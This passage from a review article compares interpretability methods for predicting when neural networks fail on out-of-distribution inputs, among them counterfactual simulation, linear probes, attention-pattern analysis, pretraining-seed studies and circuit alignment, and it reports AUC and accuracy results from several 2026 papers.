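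2. They locate the variable inside the network. A training procedure searches for a small part of the internal activity that, when copied from one sentence to another, changes the answer as the algorithm predicts.
3. For a new sentence, they copy the value of this variable into several familiar sentences that the model answers correctly. If the new sentence has the value "first", copying it into "Anna and Paul had lunch, and Anna handed the bill to" should change the answer from "Paul" to "Anna".
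4. The score is the share of familiar sentences in which the answer changes as predicted. A low score is a warning that the model did not compute the variable properly for the new sentence.

In symbols, with k familiar sentences,

score = (1/k) Σ 1{ answer after copying = answer predicted by the algorithm }.

If the prediction comes true in nine of ten sentences, the score is 0.9. The method needs no examples of wrong answers, but it has to run the model k times for each new input.

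Value probing, a method that needs less compute, trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the same part of the network. If the classifier assigns similar probabilities to the positions "first" and "second", that counts as a warning.

The other tasks were judging whether a price lies between two bounds (PriceTag), recalling facts (RAVEL), answering multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (MMLU), and following an instruction (UnlearnHP). For each task, Huang and colleagues made two kinds of OOD input by changing details that should not affect the answer, and chose changes that noticeably lowered accuracy. The table shows one change per task. The last three columns give the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones. "Confidence" is the best of four versions, and the probe is a linear classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's activations at the end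 of the prompt.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy, familiar → new | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, other currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, other examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, added distractor | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
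| UnlearnHP, rephrased prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten OOD tests, and the paper reports an average AUC gain of 13.84% over earlier methods. The advantage was largest where the algorithm was fully known, as in IOI. The gain over confidence was 0.04 on MMLU, where the researchers could describe only the multiple-choice format, and 0.03 on UnlearnHP, which is less than the standard deviation of the result. On familiar MMLU questions, confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation.

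These comparisons change both the method and the part of the network it uses, so a fairer test of whether causal features matter is to train the same kind of probe on different parts. Averaged over the ten OOD tests, a probe on the key variables had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for a probe on activity unrelated to them. The probe on the key variables did better in seven of the ten tests. Value probing averaged 0.75, only slightly above the 0.72 of the simplest confidence score, so using the right part of the network does not guarantee good predictions of failure.

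The method's main limitation is that someone has to know the algorithm. People can write down an algorithm for comparing prices, but writing one for judging whether a film review is positive is much harder. Huang and colleagues expect automated tools to propose such algorithms eventually, and their MMLU result suggests that partial knowledge of the algorithm can help a little.

The check could also miss a model that cleanly computes the wrong value. Suppose the model settles on "second" for the sentence about Kate and Tom and answers "Tom". If the researchers infer the expected position from that answer, copying "second" into other sentences works as predicted, and the score is high. A consistent shortcut could produce such errors. The changes in these experiments made familiar tasks harder to process but did not reverse an association the model had learned.

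### Causal and correlational predictions

The two papers seem to disagree about whether a feature has to cause a behavior to predict it. Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behavior. Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetic studies that link red hair to painkiller tolerance, a link that is useful for prediction even if hair color has no effect on pain.

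Much of the disagreement arises because the papers predict different things. The bracket experiments compare many models, so a side effect of learning the nesting rule can show which models learned it, even if the side effect doesn't influence any answer. Within a single model, the heads are either present or absent for all inputs, so their presence can't explain why the model gets one input right and another wrong. Explaining that requires something that varies with the computation from input to input, and a variable the model uses to compute its answer is a good candidate.

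The causal tests also differ. The ablations measure how removing a pattern changes average accuracy, and the effect on familiar data poorly predicted the effect on new data. Counterfactual simulation avoids this problem by checking each new input separately. It assumes that the mechanism gives correct answers when it works, but not that it keeps working on new data.

Li and colleagues would use a feature that predicts well even if it fails a causal test. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues for more caution, citing cases where a probe detects a concept accurately but changing the same feature does not reliably change the model's behavior. A feature that only correlates with generalization may stop predicting it when the training procedure changes. This may partly explain the drop from 0.85 to 0.73 for hierarchical heads, although the second test was also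 harder for other reasons.

The approaches also need different preparation. Learning which attention patterns go with which rule required many trained models whose OOD behavior was already known. A developer with one classifier would have to fine-tune dozens of copies and test them on labeled OOD data. Counterfactual simulation needs only one model, along with the algorithm.

In the position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (May 2026) propose a standard that would apply to both. They argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict how the model will behave under specified conditions. They suggest using such claims to write test sets that target a model's likely weaknesses. For example, if profession and gender are entangled inside a translation model, one could test it on sentences about female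 doctors before anyone has reported a problem.

The paper rates four families of methods, and none meets all three criteria. Probing comes closest, with "yes" for reproducibility and "maybe" for the other two. Attention fails all three, including prediction. That rating seems too harsh given the bracket results, where attention predicted the behavior of held-out models, though only in a small artificial setting. Lee and colleagues present no new experiments, so their paper provides a standard for judging forecasts but no new evidence that forecasts work.

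### Evidence from larger and more realistic models

Differences between models can also arise before fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning example used four cities from the same group, either the Americas or the rest of the world, and the OOD test mixed the two groups.

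The models' final pretraining losses all lay within a 5% range, but their OOD accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 models reached 30%. The tenth of the models with the lowest loss included two of these 15, about as many as expected by chance. Ranking the models by a linear probe of their internal map of the cities, run before fine-tuning, put seven of the 15 in the top tenth. Choosing a model from that tenth would have raised the chance of getting one of the 15 from about one in 18 to one in four, but would have excluded the other eight.

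In this case, the feature that predicted success also helped cause it. Supplying the cities' true coordinates inside the network raised average OOD accuracy from 17% to 90%, while supplying shuffled coordinates left it at 17%. Training a poor model to imitate a good model's internal activity raised its accuracy to about 28% after fine-tuning, while training it to imitate the good model's outputs left it at about 7%. The models already behaved similarly, so the difference lay in their internal maps. Yang and Park found that copying internal activity had a comparable effect in two Pythia language models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, but only when they copied it from the deeper layers.

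For image classifiers, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, compared circuits, the small parts of a network that carry the prediction for each class. Their score is high if the circuit for a class stays the same across domains and differs from the circuits for other classes:

score = average similarity for the same class − average similarity for different classes.

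Across 48 classifiers, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with OOD accuracy, compared with 0.58 for a common measure that compares activity instead of circuits. The paper proves that the ranking converges to the true one as the number of sampled domains grows. But the proof assumes that models with higher OOD accuracy have higher scores, which is the relationship a developer would want to establish. The researchers checked this assumption only on images.

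The most direct evidence about realistic text classifiers still comes from BERT models trained on MNLI, which are several years old. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), a newer study of detectors for machine-written text, suggests that pretraining also matters for these detectors. On text from language models not used in training, a fine-tuned detector scored 0.831, where 0.5 is chance. A linear probe on the same network before any fine-tuning scored 0.752, which is 76% of the detector's advantage over chance. A simple internal measure of how typical a text is accounted for most of what carried over to the new text, and most of what fine-tuning added worked only on familiar data. The study measured these scores with labeled text from the new sources, so they are not forecasts. To turn the finding into a forecast, someone would have to measure several pretrained models with familiar data alone,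 predict which will make the best detector, and then check the prediction on new text.
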